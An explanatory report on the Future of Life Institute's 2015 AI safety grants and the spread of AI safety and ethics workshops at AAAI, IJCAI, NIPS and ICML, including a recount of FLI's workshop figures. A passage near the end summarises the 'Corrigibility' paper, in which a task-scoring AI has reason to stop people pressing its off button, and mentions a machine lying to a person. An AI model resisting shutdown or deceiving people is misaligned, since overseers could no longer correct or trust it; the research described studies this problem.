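# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants and the rise of AI safety workshops at AI conferences

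## What were the 2015 grants, and what is a conference workshop?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. On 1 July 2015 it announced 37 grants, totalling about $7 million, for research on keeping artificial intelligence safe and beneficial. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The rest came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving.

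Over the next two years, meetings on the safety and ethics of AI multiplied at the field's main conferences: AAAI and IJCAI, the two long-established general conferences on artificial intelligence, and NIPS and ICML, the two leading ones on machine learning (NIPS was renamed NeurIPS in 2018). Most of these meetings were workshops, which are usually one-day events that volunteers run alongside a larger conference. Many of the organisers and speakers held FLI grants. It is hard to say whether the grants led to the workshops, because a research grant is not a budget for an event, and some of the grantees were prominent in the field long before FLI existed.

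### From Puerto Rico to the pledge

The program grew out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and FLI, paid for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded the press and promised that nobody's remarks would be shared outside the conference without permission. The sessions covered AI and jobs, the prospects for human-level AI, the law and ethics of autonomous systems, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass human ability. Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. The scientific organising committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and several well-known professors, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley,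 Francesca Rossi of Padua and Bart Selman of Cornell.

An open letter followed within days, calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that had helped with the conference, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signers. By the end of the year the letter had more than 8,600 signatures.

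The letter was based on a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which the conference's participants had helped to shape. It listed research that the three thought worth doing, from forecasting the labour market to studying the law on driverless cars. For computer scientists, it named four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control means ensuring that people can step in once the system is running. A second part of the document considered these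 problems in future systems that might outdo people at most cognitive tasks. The three argued that a non-negligible chance of such systems is enough to justify some research now, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

Russell and colleagues presented their list as a continuation of earlier efforts, including a panel on long-term AI futures that the president of AAAI (the association that runs the conference of the same name) convened in 2008–09. Both co-chairs of that panel, Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, sat on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference. So at least one of the four AI conferences had senior people thinking about the subject about six years before FLI had grant money.

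On 15 January 2015, Musk pledged $10 million for a worldwide research program that FLI would run. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Siegel (2015) reported that Musk gave the money because "all these leading AI researchers" were saying safety mattered and he agreed with them. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy.

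### How FLI chose the 37 teams

FLI quickly issued a request for proposals, which was circulating on mailing lists by 6 February. Hibbard (2015) forwarded a short version to one list that day in *Request for proposals*. The competition would award about $6 million of Musk's $10 million, with later rounds to follow.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the full terms. Applicants had to send a rough budget, a CV and a summary of 300 to 500 words for a project, or up to 1,000 for a research centre, by 1 March. FLI assembled a panel to screen these and invite the more promising applicants to submit a full proposal by 17 May, with a limit of 15 pages for a project or 20 for a centre. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a second panel then ranked them. FLI scored proposals on their expected benefit per dollar, taking into account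 scientific merit, the odds of success, the applicant's qualifications and the likely effect on the wider research community.

The grants were only for work on making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was at the time. It also wanted projects that other funders would pass over, and told applicants that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally not be a good candidate for the US National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory. Grantees could spend the money on salaries, modest travel and equipment, and on developing workshops, conferences or lecture series. Their universities could keep no more than 15% for overheads.

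About 300 applicants requested roughly $105 million in total. FLI funded about one in eight applications and awarded about 7% of the money requested.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy joined as a second funder. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was one of the two organisations that created Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy watched the process from inside, and its account is the most candid available, although FLI staff reviewed it before publication. Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million and required FLI to pay it out evenly, $2 million a year for three years. Many applicants wanted money for only one or two years, and funding any of these shorter projects would have left part of the third year's $2 million unspent. Open Philanthropy's staff persuaded a number of applicants to extend their projects. They then attended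 the panel's final meeting in late June, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

The staff were pleased with the outcome but had complaints about the process. They thought the schedule was too compressed, and they found fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's estimate had led them to expect. They also disliked an email in which FLI urged applicants to cut their budgets, telling them that a $250,000 project had a much better chance of being funded than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. Those applicants stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was partly responsible, though it never got to ask the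 people who withdrew. It also suspected that this pressure contributed to how few of the winning projects involved deep learning, which was then at the cutting edge of AI research.

Open Philanthropy guessed that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere without the program, but doubted that most would. That some might have is slightly at odds with FLI's stated aim of funding only what others would not. Open Philanthropy made this guess before any of the projects had begun, and it was about research projects, not workshops.

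### The money by type

FLI listed every award in its annual report, the Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2015). Added up, the list comes to this:

| Type of award | Number | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | 71% |
| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| All awards | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

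The project grants were small. Half were below about $130,000, for work that could last up to three years. Ten were below $100,000, the approximate minimum given in the request for proposals, so the email about budgets seems to have had its effect. The largest, $342,727, went to Russell for work on aligning machines' values with people's.

The single centre grant went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford to support a joint effort of his Future of Humanity Institute and CSER in Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) valued this effort at £1 million. FLI labelled only the four conference and education grants as money for bringing people together. They took about half the share that FLI had tentatively set aside for education when it wrote the request for proposals.

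The listed grants add up to $6.70 million, which matches none of the totals FLI has published. Its program page gives $6.5 million, its 1 July press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives "about $7 million", and its annual report gives $7.1 million a few pages before the list. The higher figures may describe the money available rather than the money awarded, since Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to $7,186,000. That is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the $6.5 million. The differences are too small to affect any argument about workshops. "About $7 million" is close enough for the program as a whole, and the list is the better source for individual awards.

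FLI's grant money went out in stages, not all at once in July 2015. FLI recommended each award to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the foundation paid the researcher's university or institute, which passed the money on. Most projects were due to start by September. The 2015 payments were mostly first instalments, with one or two more years of funding to follow if the work went well. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on these grants, so about $2.6 million had left the fund by December. By the time of any meeting that winter, most projects would have had only a few months of first-year funding.

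### Who the grantees were

Several grantees led or had led the organizations that hold the conferences. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who received $200,000 to study how a learning system can detect when it encounters something unfamiliar, was president of AAAI. Rossi, who received $275,000 for work on ethical principles in collective decisions, was president of IJCAI. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who received $200,000 for work on systems that explain their decisions, was a past president of AAAI. FLI named all three offices in its press release and evidently saw them as a sign that the field's establishment supported its effort.

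Many grantees had also been close to FLI before they applied. The group photograph from Puerto Rico shows 13 of the 37, including Dietterich, Rossi, Russell, Selman and Bostrom. Russell and Rossi were on FLI's scientific advisory board when Musk made his pledge, and they later received the two largest project grants. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone favoured them, since both were leading figures in AI and outside reviewers judged the proposals. But these earlier ties make it harder to tell which later events the grants caused. When the president of AAAI gives a talk on safety at AAAI, the grant is one of several possible reasons, because he already held that office and had been in Puerto Rico before he received it.

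### How a workshop comes about

A large AI conference has a main program of papers selected by reviewers, along with smaller events. Workshops are the most common of these, and NIPS held thirty-eight in December 2015. Usually, a few researchers who want a workshop on some topic write a short proposal, and volunteer workshop chairs choose among the proposals.

The calls for proposals from this period made broadly similar requests. AAAI's *Call for Proposals* for its 2016 meeting asked for about two pages covering the topic, why it mattered now, the format, three or four organisers and a list of likely attendees. IJCAI asked for two to four organisers from more than one institution. Its chairs considered the interest of the topic, the balance across all the workshops, the organisers' experience and, for a returning workshop, past attendance. They could also ask rival groups to merge. In NeurIPS's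 *NIPS 2015 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (2015), the chairs promised to favour proposals with more confirmed speakers, more time for discussion, and a mix of NIPS insiders and outsiders.

All this favours people with reputations and contacts. Whether or not a grant is involved, a well-known professor who can list six confirmed speakers has a better chance than a student with the same idea.

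The wait between proposal and event is long, as the dates for one round at each conference show:

| Conference | Proposals due | Decision | Workshops held | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2015, Montréal | 18 July 2015 | 15 August 2015 | 11–12 December 2015 | 5 months |
| AAAI-16, Phoenix | 15 June 2015 | 10 July 2015 | 12–13 February 2016 | 8 months |
| ICML 2016, New York | 12 February 2016 | 18 March 2016 | 23–24 June 2016 | 4 months |
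| IJCAI-16, New York | 3 November 2015 | 24 November 2015 | 9–11 July 2016 | 8 months |

Once the chairs accept a proposal, the organisers do nearly everything else, including building a website, advertising for papers, finding reviewers, inviting speakers, drawing up the schedule and chairing the workshop itself. Workshops are "largely autonomous from the main conference", according to ICML's call for 2016. An accepted workshop on AI safety therefore shows that the chairs thought the topic would draw an audience, but not that the conference as a body had taken a position on it.

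Workshop size varied by conference. AAAI kept its workshops to between 25 and 65 people. Most workshop rooms at NIPS in 2016 held up to 300 people and a few held up to 1,000, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2016 Call for Post-Conference Symposia & Workshops* (2016). A count of workshops across conferences can therefore give a meeting of thirty people the same weight as one of several hundred.

NIPS also held symposia, which were larger sessions on one broad theme that ran from mid-afternoon into the evening. It introduced their 2015 format "as an experiment", with room for about 1,200 people and at most three symposia, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2015 Call for Symposia*. The small number of places and the size of the audience made a symposium much harder to get than one of the thirty-eight workshops. One symposium was on deep learning, which Open Philanthropy had found underrepresented among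 FLI's projects. Another was on the science of brains and minds, and the third, "Algorithms Among Us", was on the effects of machine learning on society.

### Who pays for a workshop

The conference supplies the room, the publicity and a few free registrations. NIPS gave each workshop four registrations per day in 2015, and IJCAI gave each workshop two in 2016. Participants generally pay a fee. IJCAI charged for workshops separately from the main conference and could cancel any workshop whose attendance did not cover its costs. AAAI could cancel a workshop with too few participants.

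The machine learning conferences did not provide money for speakers. NIPS offered no travel funding, but noted that some workshops had found outside funds to bring speakers in. For its 2017 meeting, ICML warned organisers and invited speakers to expect no help with travel, lodging or other expenses. In 2016 and 2017 it also asked proposers whether they had secured funding, but did not say how much weight it gave the answer.

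Workshop organisers therefore typically have to find money for a few air fares and hotel rooms, plus student bursaries if they are generous. The sums can be tiny. One 2016 NIPS workshop, AABI's *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*, offered its younger authors $1,500 from Disney Research, shared among the winners, and the workshop's four free registrations. Even a $50,000 research grant is large by comparison, and a grant that pays for a researcher's travel can bring a speaker to a workshop without appearing in the workshop's accounts. A workshop can also go ahead with almost no money if enough of its speakers were coming to the conference anyway.

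The arrangement has hardly changed since. The *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) offers a room, basic sound equipment, poster boards and five registrations, but still no travel money. Competition for places is now strong, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals.

### What a workshop paper is worth

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals, and a paper in the main program of NIPS or ICML can greatly help a young researcher's career. Reviewers reject most submissions. In 2014, NIPS presented 414 of the 1,678 papers submitted, about a quarter, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

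Workshops are far more lenient. Practice varies, but a workshop on AI in education at the 2023 conference is a fair example. In *Generative AI for Education (GAIED)* (2024), its organisers say they accepted 33 of 48 submissions and put the accepted papers online as "non-archival" reports. A non-archival paper does not count as formally published, so its authors can still submit the work to a main conference later. NeurIPS made an explicit exception for such papers in its rule against submitting the same work twice. AAAI was somewhat more formal in 2016. It collected workshop papers into technical reports and let organisers publish through its own press.

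This leniency is useful for a new subject. People can show unfinished work, find out who else is interested and still publish formally later, with little risk to their reputations. The leniency also limits what can be concluded from a growing number of workshop papers on AI safety, because workshops could accept posters from people who had only become curious about the subject as well as from people who had committed their careers to it.

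## How did the grant money reach workshops, and how many did it reach?

Workshops need so little money that a small sum from a research budget can help one as much as a grant with "workshop" in the title. FLI's money could reach a workshop by five routes, some of which contributed much more than others to making the event happen.

FLI funded workshops most directly through a $180,000 grant to Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, to hold three of them at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York. The center's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* lists FLI as the funder. Without the grant, Wallach would have had to find another backer or drop the plan, so FLI can fairly take credit for these workshops.

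A research grant could also include money for events. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Together these would pay a part-time researcher until September 2016, with "a little extra for things like workshops". FLI published only a total for each award, so nobody can add up these extras across the 37 listed teams.

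Some research teams did much more than that. Michael Wooldridge's team at Oxford received $125,000 to lay the groundwork for a code of ethics for AI research. A grantee profile on FLI's website, *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (Kumar, 2016), lists a day of discussion in Oxford and a workshop at IJCAI among the team's activities. FLI could also add money to a grant for a single event, as it did for bursaries at that IJCAI workshop.

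In its annual report for 2016, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it had itself "co-organized and sponsored" two workshops. One was ICML's Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, and the other was a NIPS workshop called Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems. FLI did not say how much it paid. It also claimed "an important role" in a workshop on AI, ethics and safety at AAAI, without saying whether that role involved money.

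FLI's list of awards is not a complete record of the events its money supported. In its 2017 review of the program, Open Philanthropy wrote that its grant to FLI had supported the ICML workshop, which it called Jacob Steinhardt's. But the only award in Steinhardt's name on FLI's list was for a summer school. The support probably reached the workshop in some other way, perhaps as the sponsorship that FLI described.

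The weakest connection between a grant and a workshop is a grantee speaking there. Percy Liang of Stanford held a $255,160 grant for research on making AI systems predictable. He gave an invited talk at an ICML workshop on human interpretability in June 2016 (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). The talk drew on a paper from the FLI project, so the grant contributed something to the workshop. But workshops can usually find another speaker, and nothing suggests that this one depended on Liang's grant.

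### The four grants for conferences and education

Wallach's grant was the largest of the four for conferences and education, and only one of the other three was for a conventional meeting.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi* (2016), Vardi chose Washington so that policymakers and heads of funding agencies would attend. The program covered six issues, including training, the loss of middle-skill jobs and the market power of large technology companies. Vardi first planned the summit for spring 2017 and later moved it to 12 December 2017, so it had not taken place when FLI counted its workshops at the end of 2016.

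Anna Salamon's $111,757 grant was for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) describes a plan to hold a workshop in 2016 for 45 of the most promising AI students and postdocs, then keep them in touch with one another and engaged with the problem of aligning AI with human interests. Although CFAR called it a workshop, it was a training course, and researchers would not submit papers or present results there.

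Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, received $88,050 for the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), which invites 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high school students for two weeks each summer. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, reports that the program held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk over the summers of 2016 and 2017. Two other FLI grantees, Paul Christiano and Michael Webb, taught some of the classes. The grant helped to continue SPARC, which had existed since 2012.

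Both teaching grants were field-building, but they could do little for conference workshops in the short run. A 17-year-old who attended SPARC in 2016 was unlikely to organise an ICML workshop a year later. CFAR's students were closer to that stage, and some could have presented at workshops soon after the course, though Kumar's profile of Salamon lists no results from it. Open Philanthropy later made its own grants to both programs and thought FLI's two awards were likely to be valuable for similar reasons.

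The grants to Wallach and Vardi total $249,000, about 4% of the $6.70 million on FLI's list. Adding Salamon's training course raises the share to about 5%. Neither Wallach's workshops nor Vardi's summit took place at an AI conference. As far as the published descriptions show, the awards with "conference" in their label did not pay for any of the workshops at AAAI, IJCAI, NIPS or ICML. Any FLI money that reached those workshops came through research grants, top-ups and sponsorship.

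### What the Hastings workshops did

Wallach thought people working on safe and ethical machines were repeating one another's work because they belonged to different disciplines. *Silo-Busting* (Wallach, 2017), the slides for a talk at FLI's conference in Asilomar, California, listed the fields whose researchers needed to meet. They ranged from moral philosophy and deontic logic (the logic of duties and permissions) to forensics, social robotics and resilience engineering, which studies how systems cope with the unexpected.

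The first workshop brought 25 people to Garrison from 24 to 26 April 2016. Wallach designed it with Russell, Selman, the lawyer Gary Marchant and the center's staff. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach* (2016), the participants included people from AAAI, the engineers' association IEEE, the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. Some wanted to know how to program a machine to take moral considerations into account. Others were more interested in what AI would do to society, how it should be governed, or how engineers' biases and conflicts of interest might affect their work.

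Wallach did not expect the meeting to settle on a strategy. He wanted participants to see that "they weren't all reinventing the wheel", and suspected its most valuable results would be hard to measure. A more tangible result was a pilot project on the international governance of AI, which Marchant and Wallach proposed and nearly everyone there agreed to work on. The IEEE, the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the World Economic Forum later agreed to become partners.

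The second workshop, from 30 October to 1 November 2016, focused on machine ethics and on aligning machines' values with people's. The participants, most of them scientists, disagreed about whether the problem was close to being solved or might be unsolvable. Wallach thought the philosophers and social scientists tended to exaggerate the difficulties, while the computer scientists tended to underestimate them.

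The guest list matters more to the growth of the field than the discussion does. Wallach and the other organisers invited some prominent scientists who had never worked on safe AI, hoping they would make it a serious part of their research. Kumar does not report whether any of them did, and Wallach said only that he hoped a small group of leaders would influence their fields.

Wallach planned the third workshop for spring 2018. Wallach, Gomes and colleagues later produced the project's draft final report, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*. Its early chapters cover public trust and cooperation between disciplines, and in one of them Carla Gomes and Selman argue for trustworthy AI. According to the Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, the project would announce its policy recommendations on 4 December 2018,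 at events in New York and at Yale. The recommendations concerned how to gain the benefits of AI and robotics while limiting the risks to safety, privacy, accountability and fairness.

The New York event was a panel at an ethics institute. Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the project as covering safety procedures, engineering approaches, and legal and ethical oversight. Four of the five people pictured from the panel (Wallach, Russell, Selman and Rossi) had received FLI grants in 2015. So the project kept some of FLI's best-known grantees in contact for more than two and a half years.

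The recommendations came too late to influence the workshops of 2015 to 2017. If the Hastings project affected those workshops at all, it did so through the people who met in Garrison in 2016. Several of them already knew one another from Puerto Rico, so even that effect is hard to isolate.

### What FLI spent on its own conferences

FLI's accounts list conference spending separately, but most of that money went to FLI's own meetings. In 2015, FLI spent 5% of $2.9 million, or about $145,000, on conferences, which it says was mainly for the Puerto Rico conference. In 2016, it spent 6% of $2.6 million, or about $156,000, mainly to prepare for the January 2017 Asilomar conference. About 160 people attended Asilomar, twice as many as had gone to Puerto Rico.

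The 2016 figure is close to what FLI had expected to spend on that one conference, which *Future of Life Institute General Support*, by Open Philanthropy, estimates at $150,000 or more. If "mainly" means more than half, at most about $78,000 of the 2016 figure was left for all other events, including the ICML and NIPS workshops that FLI sponsored, and the real amount was probably much lower. This limit excludes top-ups to grants, which FLI may have recorded as research spending.

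The conference line came to about $300,000 over the two years, more than the $249,000 FLI awarded to Wallach and Vardi for their meetings. FLI evidently thought bringing people together was worth paying for, but it mostly did so at its own invitation-only conferences, where it could choose the guests and subjects, rather than at workshops inside other people's conferences.

### Eighty-seven workshops, or fifteen

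At the start of its annual report for 2016, the Future of Life Institute gives 87 as the number of workshops that grantees "organized and/or participated in". A few pages later, it gives a different account of the first year and a half of the grants: they had funded 15 workshops and 5 academic courses, and grantees had participated in over 60 workshops and conferences.

These figures don't necessarily conflict. If the 15 funded workshops are separate from the "over 60" that grantees attended, the total is above 75 and could be 87. But FLI did not explain how it reached any of the three numbers, and the annual report has no list of the events. The phrase "organized and/or participated in" covers both researchers who organized a workshop and those who only sat in the audience. The 87 are all called "workshops", but the "over 60" also include conferences.

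Open Philanthropy repeated FLI's figure in its 2017 review to give a rough idea of how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. Because it took the number from FLI, the review is not independent evidence for it. Open Philanthropy also wrote that the request for proposals "has resulted in" the 87 workshops. This is a stronger claim than FLI's, which covers what grantees did whether or not the grant was the reason. Open Philanthropy added that it was unsure how large the benefits were and how much of them its own money explained.

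The same report contains another sign that FLI did not check its event counts closely. For 2016, it counted the conferences its own members attended, their invitations to speak and the events they co-organised, for a total of 36. FLI described this as "an increase of 36 AI safety events from the previous year", but the same three figures for 2015 add up to 34. Apparently, the increase was 2 and somebody mistook the 2016 total for it. That total may also include some events twice, since a person who speaks at a conference also attends it.

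### A recount from eleven profiles

Grantees' profiles can be used to check the figure of 87, because most of them list workshops by name. The count here uses eleven profiles, which cover about a quarter of the money: those of Dietterich, Liang, Rossi, Russell, Salamon, Selman, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and Wooldridge. They contain 22 workshop entries, which come to 11 events after repeats are removed.

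| Event | Date | Entries | Part played by grantees or their teams | FLI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquium series, Berkeley | May–June 2016 | 5 | Grantees' institutes hosted it | Unclear |
| The Future of Artificial Intelligence, New York University | January 2016 | 4 | Attended or spoke | None known |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | June 2016 | 3 | Organised | Yes |
| First Hastings workshop | April 2016 | 3 | Organised | Yes |
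| Second Hastings workshop | October–November 2016 | 1 | Organised | Yes |
| Ethics for Artificial Intelligence, IJCAI | July 2016 | 1 | Organised | Yes |
| A day of ethical AI, Oxford | June 2016 | 1 | Organised | Unclear |
| Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, ICML | June 2016 | 1 | Spoke | None known |
| Principles of Robotics, Sheffield | April 2016 | 1 | Spoke | None known |
| Ethics in Autonomous Systems, Sheffield | November 2015 | 1 | Attended | None known |
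| Embedded Machine Learning, AAAI Fall Symposium | November 2015 | 1 | Not stated | None known |

Grantees or their teams organised five of the eleven events, and grantees' institutes hosted a sixth. FLI's money is known to have reached four events and may have reached two more. Only three of the eleven were workshops at the four main AI conferences. The AAAI Fall Symposium isn't one of the three, because AAAI runs it separately from its annual conference.

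The Berkeley colloquium accounts for more entries than any other event. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute ran it from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI is a Berkeley non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* describes lectures, open discussion and working groups, with more specialised workshops at weekends. People generally came for a single talk or workshop. The Future of Humanity Institute counted over fifty participants from 25 institutions in its review of the year, with an average of about fifteen a day. Both hosts held FLI grants ($250,000 for MIRI's project and $1.5 million for Bostrom's center), so FLI may have helped to pay for the series indirectly.

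Four profiles list this one series. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) lists it twice, once as the whole colloquium and once as its weekend workshop on transparency. A separate list of Dietterich's presentations on the same page includes a talk at the colloquium that weekend, so one trip to Berkeley appears three times. *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) also names a weekend workshop, on robustness, but puts it under the main entry. Anyone counting events from these pages would have to decide whether to count the colloquium and its weekend workshop as one workshop or two.

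The New York University symposium also appears more than once, in the profiles of Liang, Dietterich, Selman and Weller. Kumar's *AI Researcher Adrian Weller* (2016) has only two entries, the symposium and the ICML workshop on reliable machine learning, and both also appear on Liang's and Dietterich's pages. Kumar's *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016) has only two entries, for Berkeley and the first Hastings workshop, and both appear on other pages. Together, the profiles of Weller, Russell and Selman add seven entries, or eight if Selman's weekend workshop counts separately from the colloquium, but no new events.

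The profiles also leave things out, so the workshop count depends heavily on which lists a person adds up. *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (Kumar, 2016) lists only the Berkeley colloquium under workshops, but FLI's list of publications for 2016 includes a paper by Rossi for two workshops at IJCAI that summer. Steinhardt's profile lists no workshops, not even the one at ICML that Open Philanthropy called his. Russell's lists two workshops and 19 talks, at places including Davos, CERN and a digital forum in Seoul. Dietterich gave the keynote at another ICML workshop, on anomaly detection, and spoke at two White House workshops, but his profile lists all three only as presentations.

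FLI may well have reached 87 by adding up entries like these. The eleven profiles contain 22 entries, an average of two each. At that rate all 37 would contain 74, and a few busy grantees could easily account for the other 13. This is a guess about FLI's method, and the eleven are not a random sample. Several are eminent people who receive the same invitations, so their lists probably overlap more than those of the other grantees. But if even a third of the 87 were repeats, there would be fewer than 60 separate events.

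The figure of 15 funded workshops is more useful because it counts funded events rather than grantees' trips. The recount neither confirms nor refutes it. The eleven profiles list four to six funded events, which is a plausible share of 15, especially since most of the lists stop in the summer of 2016, before the NIPS workshop that FLI sponsored that December. Without a list of the 15, nobody can tell how many were at AI conferences and how many were meetings like those in Garrison.

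FLI's reports and the profiles together identify eight workshops at the four main conferences up to the end of 2016 that had some connection with FLI or its grantees: one at AAAI, two at IJCAI, three at ICML and two at NIPS. For several, the connection is only a talk or a paper. FLI's money reached at least three of the eight: the ethics workshop at IJCAI, the ICML workshop on reliable machine learning and the NIPS workshop on interpretable machine learning. The AAAI workshop would be a fourth if FLI's "important role" included paying for something. This evidence therefore supports a total of three or four funded workshops, though other records may raise it. The figure of 87 is not a count of workshops that the grants paid for.

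## What did the grants do at the AAAI and IJCAI conferences?

AAAI had a workshop on AI and ethics before FLI had awarded any grants. At the following year's workshop, grantees filled the whole afternoon. At IJCAI in 2016, a team already working on an FLI grant organised its own workshop, and FLI paid for some people to attend.

### Austin, January 2015

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organised the first of these workshops at the AAAI conference in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015. It was one of 16 workshops there, according to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI workshop series* (Albrecht, Beck and colleagues, 2015). None of the accounts of the day names a sponsor.

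Musk had made his pledge only ten days before the workshop, which had been in preparation for months. On 18 October 2014, MIRI announced in *New paper* (2014) that the workshop had accepted a paper by MIRI researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the workshop first among the results of the Puerto Rico conference, the open letters and the grants, and wrongly dates it to the spring. The workshop could not have resulted from these, because Walsh was already accepting papers for it more than two months before the Puerto Rico conference and more than eight months before FLI announced its grants.

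FLI went to Austin to find applicants. Ariel Conn, who wrote for FLI's website, describes the visit in a review of the year (Conn, 2015, *2015*). Max Tegmark, FLI's president, spoke at Walsh's workshop and presented the grants program at a separate session on funding. Russell gave a talk on the long-term future of AI to about 500 people. The timing was good for recruiting, because applications had just opened on 22 January (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*) and researchers who heard about the program in Austin still had five weeks to send a first proposal. It is unknown how many of the roughly 300 applicants first heard of the program there.

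Some future grantees were already working on the subject. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 14 papers from the workshop, including Kaj Sotala's "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI" (dblp's *AAAI Workshop*). Five months later, FLI awarded Sotala $20,000 for a project on teaching AI systems human values through human-like concept learning. Sotala had evidently chosen the topic before there was any money for it. Benja Fallenstein, who would lead MIRI's FLI project, co-wrote the paper that MIRI had announced in October.

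The University of Liverpool blog post *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), written by one of the speakers, describes the discussion. Nearly all the talks used the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. A train will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The researchers in Austin asked what changes when a computer makes the decision or advises the person at the switch. They asked whether the computer could lie, for example by claiming that the second track was empty, and whether it could tell the person that diverting the train would make them a hero. Another group was studying what makes people trust a machine so much that they stop using their own judgment.

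Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson considered a more everyday case, in which a patient at home stops taking a medicine and a machine must decide whether the lapse is serious enough to tell a health worker. They proposed a system that would learn to make this decision from ethicists. The system and a board of ethicists would decide the same series of cases, and the ethicists' explanations would then help to correct the system.

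The Liverpool team preferred to keep ethics separate from the rest of the machine's reasoning. Its robot first works out what it could do, and a filter then removes the unacceptable options. In one example, a person is about to walk into a hole, and the robot can prevent this only by colliding with them. The filter removes every option that lets the person fall, so the robot collides with them. The team used model checking, an automated search through all the states a system can reach, to prove that the filter worked as its programmer intended. The proof does not show that the programmer's priorities were right. The audience also questioned whether a separate layer could handle more complicated situations.

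Many of those present favoured a single utility function, a formula that gives every option one score covering ethics and everything else, so that the machine can choose the option with the highest score. MIRI's paper, "Corrigibility", described a danger in this design. In the paper, an AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. If a machine gets its score by finishing a task and its programmers add an off button, the machine has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, because it can't finish the task once it is off. If the programmers make shutting down score higher than finishing the task, the machine has a reason to get the button pressed. "Corrigibility" considered utility functions meant to avoid both faults and to pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new systems the machine built, but none of them met all the requirements.

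The workshop also covered teaching ethics to computer science students, the economic effects of AI and a proposed ban on autonomous weapons. The AAAI program therefore included most of the topics that FLI would fund as ethics, and some that it would fund as alignment, before the grants existed.

### Phoenix, February 2016

Walsh chaired the second workshop, AI, Ethics and Society, in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. He did not hold an FLI grant but had worked with FLI on an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which he and Russell presented at IJCAI in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The 2016 *AAAI Workshop* entry in dblp lists seven editors for the workshop's papers, including two grantees, Russell and Vardi.

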